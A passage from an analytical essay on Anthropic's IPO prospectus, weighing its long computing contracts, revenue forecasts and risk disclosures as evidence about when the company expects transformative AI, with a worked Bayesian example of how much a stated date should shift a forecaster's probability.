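Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed in two of its contracts to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by some time in 2029. The SpaceXAI contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, or more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. It is risky if demand falls next year, but it ends fairly soon. The Amazon contract costs less per year but lasts much longer, and the imaginary forecaster's curve gives a 56% chance that it will end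 before transformative AI arrives.

Anthropic can pay these bills without transformative AI if enough people buy the AI it can already build. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that the company forecast revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028. Reaching that from the third-quarter pace would require growth of about 75% a year. Revenue grew 47% in that quarter, down from 145% in the quarter before. Anthropic could also survive a bad year, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

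According to the same Observer article, Anthropic can't serve its customers if chips and data centres come late, and it pays for idle machines if businesses adopt AI slowly. The article reports that many large companies still use AI for simple jobs that older models could do.

A long plateau in AI progress would be more dangerous for Anthropic than a late AGI date in itself. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter reported came from models less than six months old, and freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak. If the best models stopped improving, cheaper ones would catch up and prices would fall, but Anthropic would still have to pay for its contracts. Its purchases are therefore a bet that it will keep improving its products, and only indirectly a bet on AGI.

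Anthropic's financial commitments also affect how long it can afford to pause. The company says that a shortage of computing power limits its business more than a shortage of demand does, so a six-week delay would cost it little because it can use the idle chips to serve paying customers. A year's delay would be very expensive because the company would be selling old models against rivals' newer ones.

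### Commercial interest and stated dates

Forecasting an early arrival can help a company raise money, hire researchers and persuade customers not to wait. It can also bring regulation and frighten buyers, so it isn't always in a company's commercial interest. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, because the company wanted to look as much like a normal business as possible. In his reading, the core of its business plan is AI that improves itself, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic was also asking the industry to slow down.

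The timing of an announcement can also serve more than one purpose. Amodei's second essay came out 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Tech Trenches notes that the shares rose about 7% the morning the essay came out, but index funds had to buy them that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay. Investors at least didn't seem to regard a six-week delay as a serious cost.

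Companies are more careful in a prospectus than in an interview because of legal liability, and they list many possible dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings at the University of Florida, as saying that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's list includes a warning that new models could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. This shows that Anthropic considers the possibility real enough to disclose, but not how likely the company thinks it is.

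How much a forecaster can learn from a company's stated date depends on how likely the company would have been to state it if it believed something else. Suppose a company that privately expects transformative AI by 2030 would say so 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would say so 60% of the time. Suppose also that the company's private view is right in either case. Hearing the early date should then raise the imaginary forecaster's probability from 27% to 36%. If both kinds of company would give that date 90% of the time, she would learn nothing from hearing it.

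Actions that cost money are better evidence, but she has to work out what they show. The computing contracts show that Anthropic expects a great deal of revenue. The staff transfer is more relevant to an early arrival, because it takes people away from building the next model. Dozens of people plus another 100 or so make up roughly 3% of a company of about 5,300.
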